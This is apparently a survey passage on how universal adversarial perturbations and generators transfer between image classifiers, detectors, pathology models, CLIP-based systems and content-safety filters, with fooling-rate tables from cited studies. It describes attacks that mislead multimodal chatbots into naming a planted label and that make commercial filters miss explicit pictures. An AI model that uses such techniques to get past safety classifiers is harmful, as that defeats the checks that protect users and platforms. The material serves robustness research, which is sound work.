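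Each pattern's fooling rate on the network it was built for was at most two percentage points lower for new validation pictures than for the pictures used to build it. A pattern built from only 500 pictures, one for every two categories, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

Switching to a new network made a much bigger difference. The table gives the fooling rates for five of the six networks.

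| Pattern computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

With GoogLeNet included, there are 30 ways to pair a pattern with a network other than its own. The fooling rates for these pairs ranged from 39% to 74% and averaged 52%, compared with about 10% for random noise.

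The four highest transfer rates, all between 71% and 74%, come from two pairs of closely related networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ by only three layers, while VGG-F and CaffeNet are both eight-layer networks of similar design. The other 26 rates average 49%, and none is above 64%. Networks with similar names are not always closely related. VGG-F's pattern changed 72% of CaffeNet's labels but only 42% of VGG-16's.

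Transfer also depends on which network the pattern comes from. VGG-16's pattern changed 63% of VGG-F's labels, while VGG-F's pattern changed 42% of VGG-16's. A symmetric measure of how similar two networks are, such as the cosine between their weak directions, can't explain this gap by itself. A pattern that changes more labels on its own network also doesn't necessarily transfer better. The VGG-F and CaffeNet patterns had the highest rates on their own networks and averaged 50% on the other networks, whereas the VGG-16 and VGG-19 patterns had the lowest rates on their own networks and averaged 62% on the others.

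Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a pattern computed on VGG-19 would probably fool an unknown network on a new picture, because its fooling rate was above 53% on each of the other five networks. But all six were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and all were trained on the same ImageNet training set. The table also includes only one of each network's many patterns.

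### Fixed patterns against directions

Choi and Farnia repeated the experiment in 2022 to compare ordinary fixed patterns with universal directions. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and trained six networks on each: two ResNets, DenseNet-121, CaffeNet, VGG-19 and EfficientNet-V2-S. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 10% of the average picture's, compared with 4% for the ℓ2 patterns of 2016.

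The table averages their fooling rates over the six networks, with every pattern or direction tested on the network that produced it.

| Dataset | Ordinary fixed pattern | Direction, same multiple for every picture | Direction, free multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 77% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 90% | 91% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 72% | 92% | 95% |

On ImageNet, adding the same multiple of a direction to every image beat the ordinary fixed pattern by 20 points, so most of the directions' advantage came from a better way of choosing the vector.

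The ordinary patterns also look weak. On CaffeNet they changed 77% of labels, while the 2016 procedure changed 86% with less than half the budget relative to the size of the picture. On VGG-19 the rates were 80% and 85%. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of the networks. Choi and Farnia do say they are comparing directions with gradient-based patterns, and that the 2016 procedure is a different method. In their results, GUAP, an older method that can do more to a picture than add a pattern, averaged 94% on ImageNet, almost the same as the directions.

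In the ImageNet transfer tests, the direction had a higher fooling rate than the ordinary fixed pattern in all 30 pairings, averaging 63% against 42%. This is the best evidence that directions transfer between networks more easily, but the directions were already stronger on their own networks. When moved to another network, the directions' fooling rate fell by 31 points on average and the fixed patterns' by 30. The directions' advantage was therefore about the same after transfer (21 points) as before it (23 points).

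Choi and Farnia's game predicts that directions transfer better because a classifier can't undo them by subtraction. Testing that explanation would require transferring the same vector twice, once with the same multiple for every image and once with a multiple chosen separately for each image. The published transfer comparison includes only the second version.

Their data show only a weak link between similar directions and high transfer. Across the 15 pairs of ImageNet networks, the correlation between the size of the cosine and the average transfer rate is about 0.2. DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-V2-S had the least similar directions, with a cosine of 0.13, yet the average transfer rate between them was 74%. CaffeNet and EfficientNet-V2-S had a cosine of 0.32 but an average rate of 50%. The sample is small and the pairs share networks, but these results give little support to using the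 cosine to predict transfer.

### A surrogate that never trained on the target's labels

In both experiments, the surrogate and the target had trained on the same labelled pictures, which an outsider attacking a private classifier usually won't have. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, did not assume access to those pictures. Their only surrogate was a public CLIP model. To attack ImageNet classifiers, they computed the pattern on pictures from a larger collection, after removing every category that ImageNet classifiers use. The attacker still has to know the target's list of labels and roughly what size of picture it takes.

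The attack is targeted, so it succeeds only if the classifier returns a label chosen in advance. CLIP represents pictures and phrases as points in the same space, and adding the pattern to a picture moves the picture's point. The method adjusts the pattern until this movement is in the direction from a phrase for the picture's real content to a phrase for the target label, and away from phrases for the other labels. It also rotates, shifts and partly covers the altered pictures while computing the pattern, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact view.

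Xu and colleagues tested the pattern on 23 ImageNet networks from seven families. They also tried two other public models, SigLIP and ImageBind, as the surrogate. SigLIP, like CLIP, is trained on pictures and captions, while ImageBind also covers other kinds of data, such as sound.

| Target family | CLIP surrogate | SigLIP surrogate | ImageBind surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 70.9% | 88.2% |
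| DenseNet | 80.1% | 69.5% | 76.7% |
| ResNet | 77.2% | 49.8% | 70.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 46.7% | 59.5% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 62.5% | 76.3% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 14.7% | 39.4% |
| Swin | 40.8% | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Average | 69.7% | 51.5% | 65.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is the result for MobileNet. The average over families was 70%, and the rate for Swin was 41%. ViT and Swin are transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches and differ more from the convolutional networks of 2016 than those networks differ from each other. Even 41% is high for a targeted attack with 1,000 possible labels, since a random guess would match the target 0.1% of the time. The target label was among Swin's five highest-ranked answers for 99.7% of the pictures.

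These rates can't be compared directly with those of 2016. Causing a network to output a chosen label is harder than merely changing its label, so the fooling rate of the same pattern would be at least about as high. But each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps, more than three times the 10 steps allowed in 2016. When Xu and colleagues varied this limit on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 96% at 32 steps to 93% at 24 and 71% at 16. Ten volunteers with experience in adversarial robustness could mostly see the perturbation at 32 steps, although they called only a third of those pictures abnormal. At 16 steps, they judged it invisible in 65% of pictures.

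Success also depended heavily on the random rotations, shifts and covered patches. Without them, the success rate fell from 78% to 2% on ImageNet ResNets and from 66% to 0.4% on VGG networks. CLIP and the target networks were the same in both versions, so the simpler method failed to find a weakness that they share. A failed transfer may therefore reflect a poor attack method rather than the absence of a shared weakness.

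The attack's success also depends on how the target network was trained. It succeeded on an average of 97% of pictures on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but its success rates on 13 networks built to resist adversarial perturbations were between 15% and 30%.

Xu and colleagues then added patterns aimed at "hen" to 100 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16 steps, and submitted them by hand to four image search services and three chatbots of the time. They report success rates of 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o, including answers that mentioned both the hen and the real object. Claude named only the hen for 52% of pictures, and GPT-4o did so for 16%. GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural overlay on another 24% of pictures, which the researchers counted as detection. The 84% success rate for Baidu's image search also includes results that only resembled the target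 or came from a related category.

### Comparing one attack with another

Researchers have proposed many methods for making perturbations transfer, and nearly every paper reports an improvement. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred of these methods and retested them under common conditions. In most tests, they computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 steps, applied them to 1,000 pictures, and targeted seven other ordinary networks and five defences. None of the review's six categories covers fixed universal patterns, so its results apply to such patterns only indirectly.

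Several of the reported improvements disappeared. VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%, while two later methods of the same type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to unfair comparisons, in which a new method is tested against weak or unsuitable ones. For example, some papers compared methods that transform the picture during the computation only with methods that don't, although the first type usually transfers better. Choi and Farnia's comparison may be unfair in a similar way, because the fixed patterns in their experiment were weak.

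The attack method can matter more than the target network. I-FGSM, a basic repeated-step attack, fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures but a ViT on only 7.5%. With the same surrogate, budget and pictures, a newer method, OPS, fooled the ViT on 90.6%. Someone who tested only I-FGSM might have concluded that perturbations from convolutional networks hardly affect transformers.

Results from different papers can be even harder to compare. This benchmark and the study by Xu and colleagues both include FFT, a targeted attack that computes a new perturbation for each picture, and both use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Xu and colleagues report 79% success on VGG networks, while Wang and colleagues report 12% on VGG-16. But Xu and colleagues use a default budget twice as large and different target labels, and the networks may have different weights. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use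 the newer weights in a popular software library because networks with those weights are harder to fool.

The benchmark's averages include the ResNet-50 that produced the perturbations, which raises the average for I-FGSM from 22% to 28%. The success rate also counts pictures that a network would have mislabeled without any attack. This may explain why one defended network has a rate of about 40% under most of the weaker attacks.

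Wang and colleagues also recommend saving altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them. Many experiments keep the altered pixel values at full precision, but an attacker who uploads a picture has to round them to whole numbers and may lose more detail to compression.

### Success across scenes

A study of driving software suggests that networks that are weak against per-image attacks aren't necessarily weak against universal ones, so benchmarks of per-image attacks may be less useful here. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners, networks that choose a car's path from its camera images. All four score a fixed list of possible paths and take the highest-scoring one, with no separate safety check afterwards.

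The researchers attacked each planner in two ways, with full access to its weights. One attack computed a new perturbation for every camera image in at most 8 steps. The other used a universal patch, a single printed-looking image that they optimised across many scenes and digitally placed on nearby vehicles. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planner caused a collision. The collision rates without an attack differ between the two experiments, so each attack has its own baseline.

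| Planner | Per-image attack: before and after | Universal patch: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

GTRS-DP had the largest increase in collisions under the per-image attack and the smallest under the patch. For DiffusionDrive, collisions rose by 37 points under the per-image attack and 12 under the patch. The attacks differ in more than universality, since the per-image attack slightly changes the whole front view and the patch completely covers part of a vehicle. Still, the results suggest that a network's weakness to per-image attacks may not predict its weakness to fixed patterns.

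A patch with random texture barely changed the collision rates of the three GTRS planners but raised DiffusionDrive's from 1.3% to 2.2%. The separate "attack success rate" was much less informative, since on GTRS-DP it was 55% for the random patch and 61% for the optimised one.

In this comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each planner. The patches are universal across scenes, and the attack method works on all four planners. The collision rates above do not measure whether a patch made for one planner would also affect another.

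### Predicting the rate on an unseen network

One successful test shows that a pattern can transfer from one network to another, and a table of many tests also gives an average for the networks in it. But someone deciding whether to release a pattern, or whether a particular classifier is at risk, needs to know how the pattern would affect a network that nobody has tested.

With 50,000 test pictures, the sampling error on each fooling rate in the 2016 table is less than half a percentage point. The rate on an unseen network is much less certain, because each pattern was tested on only five other networks. The VGG-19 pattern's rates on those five ranged from 54% to 74% and averaged 61%. If the five were a random sample of networks whose fooling rates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth network would run from about 38% to 85%.

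Suppose a pattern reaches a chosen threshold on all five networks in a test. We can then be 95% confident only that it would fall short on at most 45% of networks in the same population. Success on 23 independent networks would lower that limit to 12%. But related networks tend to give related results, and if the 23 count as only seven independent families, the limit is 35%.

In practice, researchers choose networks that are public, well known and easy to run, so the networks they test aren't a random sample either. Most were trained on the same few datasets. A private classifier may have different training data, use a different input size, or sharpen and compress pictures before classifying them. A confidence interval computed from public networks doesn't account for those differences.

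Knowing a network's family helps predict how well a pattern will transfer to it, though the result can still be surprising. The VGG-F pattern had a fooling rate of 72% on CaffeNet, compared with an average of 45% on the other networks it was transferred to in 2016. Someone who knew how similar VGG-F and CaffeNet are would have guessed a rate above that average, but would have been unlikely to predict the exact figure.

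Success on public classifiers also may not predict success on deployed services. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a rival method called CGNC averaged 67% on ImageNet networks, only three points below their own method. On the seven search services and chatbots, CGNC averaged 11% and their method 69%. CGNC used a surrogate trained on ImageNet, which may have helped it only on classifiers trained on the same pictures.

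Transfer tables also don't show whether the same pictures fail on each network, which an attacker would want to know. Suppose a pattern has a 50% fooling rate on two networks. It might change the labels of the same half of the pictures on both networks, or of a different half on each. In the first case, an attacker could identify the vulnerable pictures on a public network and use only those against a private one.

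The uncertainty is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A defender wants assurance that no pattern in circulation will work, and a low average success rate on other networks can't provide it. An attacker who can query the target can test a pattern directly. Even a pattern that fails may be a useful starting point for a further attack. When Xu and colleagues used theirs to begin a query-based attack on a ResNet-50, the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the pictures needed no more than 12.

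## Experiments across datasets and tasks

A pattern that fools several object classifiers may still fail on X-rays, or on a network that draws boxes around objects. Researchers have tested transfer to new datasets and to new tasks, but studies differ in what they transfer. Some reuse one fixed pattern. Others reuse a generator, a trained network that makes a different pattern for each image. Per-image attacks reuse only a surrogate model, which researchers use to compute a new perturbation for each image.

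Of these experiments on whether perturbations transfer across datasets and tasks, only those with a fixed pattern test whether a single direction can be reused. Suppose two networks have identical decision boundaries, and the shortest route to the boundary points in an unrelated direction for each image. An attack computed separately for each image on one network would always work on the other, but a single pattern might fool neither. A shared weakness is necessary for a reusable direction to exist, but not sufficient.

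### One fixed pattern

The test on detectors in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* changed the network and the task but kept the same kind of picture. The researchers computed their pattern on 500 training pictures from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and tested it on other pictures from it. The surrogate, VGG16, listed the objects in each picture. The researchers used only its final labels, so they built the pattern by trial and error. They tried both adding and subtracting a faint diagonal stripe, and kept whichever version changed more labels.

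YOLOv3 got 35 of the 64 test pictures wrong with the pattern, but the researchers don't report how many it got wrong without it. Some of the 35 errors are probably ordinary mistakes. *Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) gives YOLOv3 a mean average precision of 59 on unaltered PASCAL VOC pictures. This is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or places its boxes badly. For the face detector, the researchers give only examples, such as a baby's face that it missed and "faces" that it found on a table and on a girl's hands.

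The pattern may also have been fairly strong in the detection test. The researchers don't give a separate ℓ2 length for that test, but in their ImageNet tests they used about 4,000, twice the 2016 budget. At a length of about 3,900, the pattern fooled a ResNet-50 on 43% of pictures, compared with 8% at about 1,100.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has better controls. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on images of tissue, which developers build on for tasks such as recognising tumours. Wang, Yang and colleagues computed one pattern on UNI2-h and tested it on that model and six others. They used 900 images of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes, and let the pattern change each pixel value by at most 20 steps.

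Wang and colleagues computed the pattern without using a classifier. They adjusted it until UNI2-h's representations of the altered pictures pointed away from those of the originals. To test the pattern, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representations of clean pictures, then added the pattern to new pictures.

| Model under attack | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
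|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the surrogate) | 97% | 12% |
| Virchow2 | 97% | 26% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96% | 49% |

Random guessing among nine equally common classes would be right 11% of the time, so the pattern left UNI2-h with almost no useful information. Random noise within the same limit barely affected any of the seven models.

The researchers then applied the same pattern to pictures of six tumour types, including bladder and kidney tumours, from a separate collection. Accuracy fell by about 20% across the models, much less than the drops of 48 to 85 percentage points in the table. The pattern still worked on new pictures with new labels, but most of its strength evidently depended on the pictures being like those used to compute it.

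The task also stayed much the same, since in both tests a classifier sorts small images of tissue. Wang and colleagues expect systems that diagnose from whole slides to do worse too, because many use the same representations. They left tests of those systems, and of segmentation and cell counting, for later work.

It is less clear why one pattern should work on seven models. The researchers suggest that the models, although trained independently, learned to represent tissue in similar ways. But all seven are also vision transformers, and the experiments focused on models that divide a picture into squares 14 pixels wide. The pattern often has a visible grid, which Wang and colleagues attribute to this division. Part of the transfer may therefore come from how the models divide a picture rather than from anything they learned about tissue. Testing the pattern on a convolutional network, or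 on a transformer with squares of another size, would help to separate the two explanations.

The group also computed patterns on several models at once, switching the surrogate every few steps. Models in the pool lost more accuracy than models outside it. As the pool grew, the effect on outside models became broader and more even, while each model in the pool lost less accuracy. This is consistent with the pattern having to divide a fixed budget between weaknesses that all the models share and weaknesses specific to one model.

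Huang and colleagues' test of patterns computed on CLIP encoders is still the broadest test of fixed patterns across tasks, though it was between systems with similar encoders. Choi and Farnia let the multiple of the direction vary from picture to picture, but none of these experiments did. Choosing the multiple for each picture would work at least as well as using the fixed pattern, but these results can't show how much it would add when the task changes.

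### A generator in place of a pattern

A generator takes a picture and returns an altered version, and a clipping step then keeps each pixel's change within the budget. Training adjusts the generator so that a surrogate network's responses to the original and altered pictures differ more. After training, attacking a new picture takes one pass through the generator, without the surrogate. Neither training the generator nor altering a picture requires access to the target.

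In 2019, Naseer and colleagues tested whether the generator has to train on the same kind of images it will later be used to attack. They trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them against ImageNet classifiers. Their training procedure relied on the label probabilities output by the surrogate. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) uses the same design but measures the difference between the original and perturbed images at a middle layer of the surrogate instead.

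Nakka and Salzmann looked at what individual filters in several networks respond to. Early filters responded to edges and colours, middle ones to textures, and late ones to whole objects. The texture filters looked alike across networks, datasets and tasks. They also found that disturbing the early filters took larger perturbations. This evidence suggests that networks, at least convolutional ones, are more likely to share a weakness in their middle layers than in their early ones.

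They compared the two methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 10 steps, using each of five networks as both surrogate and target. The table shows the average fooling rate over the 20 pairings in which the surrogate and target differ.

| Generator's training pictures | Method of Naseer and colleagues | Method of Nakka and Salzmann |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76% | 87% |
| Comics | 76% | 89% |
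| Paintings | 71% | 85% |
| Chest X-rays | 37% | 57% |

Comics worked as well as ImageNet pictures, although there were only 40,000 of them against 1.2 million. X-rays cost 30 points with one method and 39 with the other. Even so, the resulting rates are several times those that Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu found for random noise at the same budget. (Nakka and Salzmann's own averages for the last three rows are about two to six points higher because they include attacks on the surrogate itself.)

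In all of these tests the surrogate had been trained on ImageNet, so even a generator trained without ordinary photographs learned from a network trained on over a million of them. Nakka and Salzmann therefore ran a harder test, in which the surrogate was a network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. Their method still fooled ImageNet classifiers on 68.5% of pictures on average, and Naseer and colleagues' method fooled them on 50%. A shared architecture doesn't seem to explain this, because the X-ray network is a DenseNet-121, and the DenseNet-121 among the targets had an average rate of 75%, about the same as VGG-16 and a little below SqueezeNet.

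This may be weaker evidence than it looks that networks with unrelated training share a weakness. Rajpurkar and colleagues, who introduced the X-ray network in 2017, started it from weights already trained on ImageNet. If Nakka and Salzmann's copy began the same way, the surrogate and its targets had a common origin.

They also used the same kind of generator to attack four versions of SSD, an object detector, each with a different backbone. With a budget of 16 steps, the detectors' mean average precision on 4,952 images fell from 63 to about 10, whether the generator had trained on comics, paintings or ImageNet. The method of Naseer and colleagues lowered it to between 14 and 21. Random noise can't explain drops this large, because in tests by Zeng and colleagues, noise with the same budget lowered the scores of two other detectors by only about six points.

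The generator's attack was slightly more effective when the detector's backbone matched the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and comics as the training images, the detector with a VGG-16 backbone scored 3.6, and the other three scored between 4.3 and 8.0. All four had lost nearly all of their ability to find objects.

Zeng and colleagues designed their generator to work across tasks. They produced heatmaps of the image regions that most influence a classifier, a detector and a segmentation network, and merged them into one map. They then trained the generator to shift a classifier's heatmap towards the regions that had little influence on any of the three networks. The table gives the results for networks not used in training, with a budget of 16 steps. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and a perfect score is 100 for both tasks.

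| Network and task | Unaltered | Random noise | Per-image attack designed for classifiers | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, detection | 59 | 54 | 27 | 20 |
| Faster R-CNN, detection | 51 | 45 | 19 | 17 |
| DeepLabv3, segmentation | 76 | 71 | 38 | 32 |
| FCN, segmentation | 70 | 64 | 30 | 23 |

The per-image attack's column is more informative because the generator had trained on a detector and a segmentation network, so neither task was new to it. The per-image attack combined existing methods for fooling classifiers and made no special provision for other tasks, yet it still did most of the damage. With a budget of 10 steps, the two were almost level on Faster R-CNN, at 31.4 and 31.1. Zeng and colleagues' own results suggest that a weakness found through classification already extends to detection and segmentation, although they present single-task attacks as poorly suited to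 other tasks.

Generators give only indirect evidence about a single universal direction. Nakka and Salzmann noticed that their perturbations consist of repeating textures that match those the most disturbed filters respond to. If a generator puts nearly the same texture on every picture, a fixed copy of that texture might work almost as well. A simple test would be to add the perturbation made for one picture to the others. Their published results always pair a picture with its own perturbation, so they are compatible with a universal direction across tasks but don't demonstrate one.

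The distinction between a trained generator and a pattern matters less to someone who only wants to misuse the result. Much like a pattern, a generator is a file that people can copy and use without access to the target. Using it takes slightly more skill and computing power than adding a pattern to an image.

### Per-image attacks on a common backbone

In the pathology study, Wang and colleagues compared a separate perturbation for each image, one for each tissue class, and a single one for all images. They computed all three kinds for UNI2-h, which had an accuracy of 97% without an attack.

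| Perturbation | Accuracy on the pictures used to compute it | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One per picture | 0% | 95% |
| One per class | 1% | 30% (same class) |
| One for all pictures | 14% | 12% |

The per-image perturbations always worked on the images they were made for but had almost no effect on others. The comparison with the universal pattern isn't exact, because that pattern targeted the representation and the two per-image attacks targeted the classifier's answer. Still, it shows that the success of a per-image attack can be weak evidence about fixed patterns, and much of the evidence on transfer across tasks comes from per-image attacks.

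*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of tasks. The researchers asked whether someone with only a public CLIP encoder could attack systems that other developers had built from CLIP. They targeted 11 segmentation systems, six object detectors and three captioning systems, two of which also answer questions about pictures.

They computed every perturbation on a CLIP encoder, usually without knowing which version the target used. At every stage of the encoder, their method separately turns the representation of each small region of the picture away from its original direction. It needs no labels or examples of the target's task. The budget was 8 steps, smaller than in any of the generator experiments. They compared the method with unaltered pictures and earlier attacks, but not with random noise.

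The table shows four of the results for a transformer surrogate. Both attacks disturb the encoder's internal representations, but the older one measures distance and the newer one measures direction. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Task and system | Unaltered | Older cross-task attack | Method of Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, SAN | 54 | 34 | 6 |
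| Detection of familiar categories, Detic | 51 | 41 | 20 |
| Captioning, LLaVA | 107 | 101 | 57 |
| Question answering, LLaVA | 54 | 53 | 38 |

Captioning and question answering would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with the older attack. As with transfer between ImageNet networks, a failed attempt may be due more to the attack's weakness than to the target's robustness.

The pattern of damage fits the idea that systems inherit the weakness from CLIP. The detectors in this study can use what CLIP learned to find categories that were absent from their own training. Under the strongest attack, they kept 29% of their normal performance on familiar categories but only 14% on new ones, where they rely more on CLIP. Question-answering systems lost the least performance, keeping 67%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems can often infer an answer from the wording of the question,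 so they depend less on the picture.

Systems with different tasks also tended to make the same mistake. In one example, most of them reported a person in a scene with no people. Hu and colleagues think some detectors are biased towards people because "person" is the most frequent category in their training data, but this wouldn't explain why captioning systems made the same error.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied inherited weaknesses on a much larger scale but across a narrower range of tasks. They made 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds and flower species. They retrained the whole network for some classifiers and only the new final layers for others. They then attacked each classifier with per-image perturbations computed on other classifiers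 from the same backbone, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. They report using standard attack settings from earlier studies but do not state the perturbation budget.

Their simplest attack used no fine-tuned surrogate. It pushed an image's representation in the public backbone away from the original, and it transferred better than almost all the attacks built on fine-tuned classifiers. An attacker who knows the backbone may therefore gain little by guessing how the developer adapted it.

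Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack that queries the target, but they allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per picture. They say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. Their success rate also counts every wrong label, including those that a classifier would have given without an attack. For CIFAR-100 classifiers made from one family of backbones, the average success rate was 99%, which is also the error rate of random guessing among 100 classes. Without the classifiers' error rate on unaltered pictures, readers cannot tell how much of the 99% the attack caused.

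The more basic limitation is that every surrogate had the same backbone as its target. The 20,000 comparisons show how transfer varies among related networks, but they include no unrelated networks to compare with. The experiment comparing two attackers does not fill this gap, because both attackers' surrogates started from the target's backbone. One attacker had only the backbone, while the other also knew everything about how the developer trained the target but lacked the target's weights. The two were about equally successful.

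### Is it the pretraining or the task?

If transfer across tasks depends on shared pretraining, attacks should transfer less well when the surrogate's pretraining changes, but not when only its task changes. Hu and colleagues tested both changes using surrogates with the same architecture but different training. They attacked seven versions of three segmentation systems that use CLIP. The table shows segmentation scores averaged over the seven versions.

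| Surrogate | Pretraining and final task | Average score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pictures unaltered | 53 |
| Transformer | Matching pictures with captions | 20 |
| Transformer | ImageNet classification | 37 |
| ConvNeXt | Matching pictures with captions | 11 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet classification | 31 |
| ConvNeXt | Matching pictures with captions, then ImageNet classification | 11 |

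The surrogates trained only on ImageNet caused about half as large a drop as those with CLIP-style pretraining. The surrogate in the last row ended up as an ImageNet classifier, like the one above it, but it began with CLIP-style pretraining and was as effective as the surrogate that never learned to classify. In this experiment, the size of the drop depended on the surrogate's pretraining rather than its final task.

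Hu and colleagues computed perturbations that maximised the error of SAN, one of the segmentation systems, and these lowered the score of another, CAT-Seg, from 57 to 39. Perturbations from a plain CLIP encoder lowered it to 7, even though the encoder doesn't do segmentation. The two attacks used different objectives as well as different surrogates, so the gap can't be attributed to the surrogate alone.

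Network architecture also mattered, but less consistently. For two systems with a transformer backbone, attacks from the convolutional ConvNeXt surrogate did slightly more damage than those from the matching transformer surrogate. Other systems with the same backbone were much more vulnerable to attacks from the transformer surrogate.

Fine-tuning provides a second test of whether a target inherits its weakness. If it does, further training that changes the inherited weights should reduce the weakness. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks from fine-tuned surrogates were almost as successful as white-box attacks when the developer had trained only the target's final layers, but much less effective when the developer had retrained the whole network. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that variants of one language model have closely aligned representations.

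Hu and colleagues attacked only CLIP-based systems, so their results can't show whether CLIP encoders work better because they share pretraining with the target or because they are better surrogates for any target. The second explanation is plausible, since CLIP-style training differs from ImageNet classification in the amount and variety of data as well as in its objective. Xu and colleagues had considerable success using CLIP to attack ImageNet classifiers that contain no CLIP encoder, which suggests that some of its advantage does not come from shared pretraining. Separating the two explanations would require attacking both CLIP-based and other systems with both CLIP and ImageNet surrogates.

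The other gap is that patterns still transfer substantially between models without common pretraining. In the table, patterns from surrogates trained only on ImageNet lowered the scores of CLIP-based systems by 16 and 22 points. The pathology models didn't start from the same weights either, and a pattern from one still disabled others, though they had all trained on similar pictures. So common pretraining strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it.

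The older experiments are harder to interpret because developers have usually built detectors and segmentation systems on a backbone trained to classify ImageNet pictures, then added the parts that draw boxes or outlines. When a perturbation from an ImageNet classifier disrupts such a detector, the two models may share much of their training even though their tasks differ. The results of Nakka and Salzmann and of Zeng and colleagues may therefore depend on shared pretraining more than their descriptions as cross-task attacks suggest.

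Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations can also remove most of the weakness. Nakka and Salzmann tried their generator on two networks trained this way. With a budget of 16 steps, it raised their error rates by only 3 and 7 percentage points, although both networks were already wrong on about half of the unaltered pictures.

The target's backbone is therefore probably a better guide than its task to whether an attack will transfer. A captioning system and a detector that both use CLIP may share more weaknesses than two detectors with unrelated backbones. The direct evidence for this comes from per-image attacks. Researchers have not yet varied pretraining and task separately for fixed patterns, as Hu and colleagues did for their surrogates. To do so, they would compute one pattern on each of two surrogates with the same architecture but different pretraining, then add both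 patterns, unchanged, to the input images of systems from each pretraining family that perform several different tasks.

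## Tests on content-safety classifiers

The transfer experiments on detectors, captioning systems and tissue classifiers did not include content-safety classifiers, which people have the most reason to evade. Researchers have tested these much less often than object classifiers, and mostly with a separate perturbation for each picture. Many of the tests count either missed harmful pictures or false alarms, but not both.

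### From object labels to explicit content

*Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2020) provides the most direct evidence that perturbations computed on object classifiers can also affect classifiers that flag explicit images. Lu, Jia and colleagues computed perturbations on two public object classifiers and submitted the altered pictures to one commercial image-analysis service. They used 100 pictures from each dataset because the service charged for every query. The table shows how often the service gave the same answer for the altered picture as for the original. The ranges cover both object classifiers.

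| Perturbations | Object label unchanged | Explicit picture still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New method of Lu and colleagues | 23–25% | 31–35% |
| Two older methods | 37–49% | 57–62% |

With the new method, the service missed 65% to 69% of the explicit pictures. Each figure has a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way, so the small differences between the two object classifiers could be due to chance.

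The labels changed more often than the explicit-content decisions in every comparison, but this doesn't show that the filter was harder to fool, because the two tests had different criteria. The label test counted any change in the service's top answer. In one published example, the answer changed from "barn owl" to "vertebrate", which is still true of an owl. An explicit picture counted as missed only if the service no longer rated it as likely or very likely to be adult content.

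The explicit-content test included no safe pictures, so it can't show whether the perturbations also caused false alarms. Lu and colleagues didn't report results for random noise of the same size. Anything that makes pictures harder to read will cause a filter that works by recognising sexual content to miss some of it. Some of the misses may therefore come from general disruption rather than from a weakness the filter shares with the object classifiers.

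Lu and colleagues considered an evader who must defeat several checks at once, such as a spammer who puts a web address on a pornographic picture and must get it past both a text reader and an explicit-content filter. But they tested each function on a different set of pictures, apart from labelling and object detection, so they did not measure how many pictures would have passed both checks. Each picture also had its own perturbation, so the results are evidence of cross-task transfer but not of a universal direction.

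Commercial services have changed since then, but *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that altering pictures still caused three current services to switch some decisions from "unsafe" to "safe".

### Misses and false alarms in guard models

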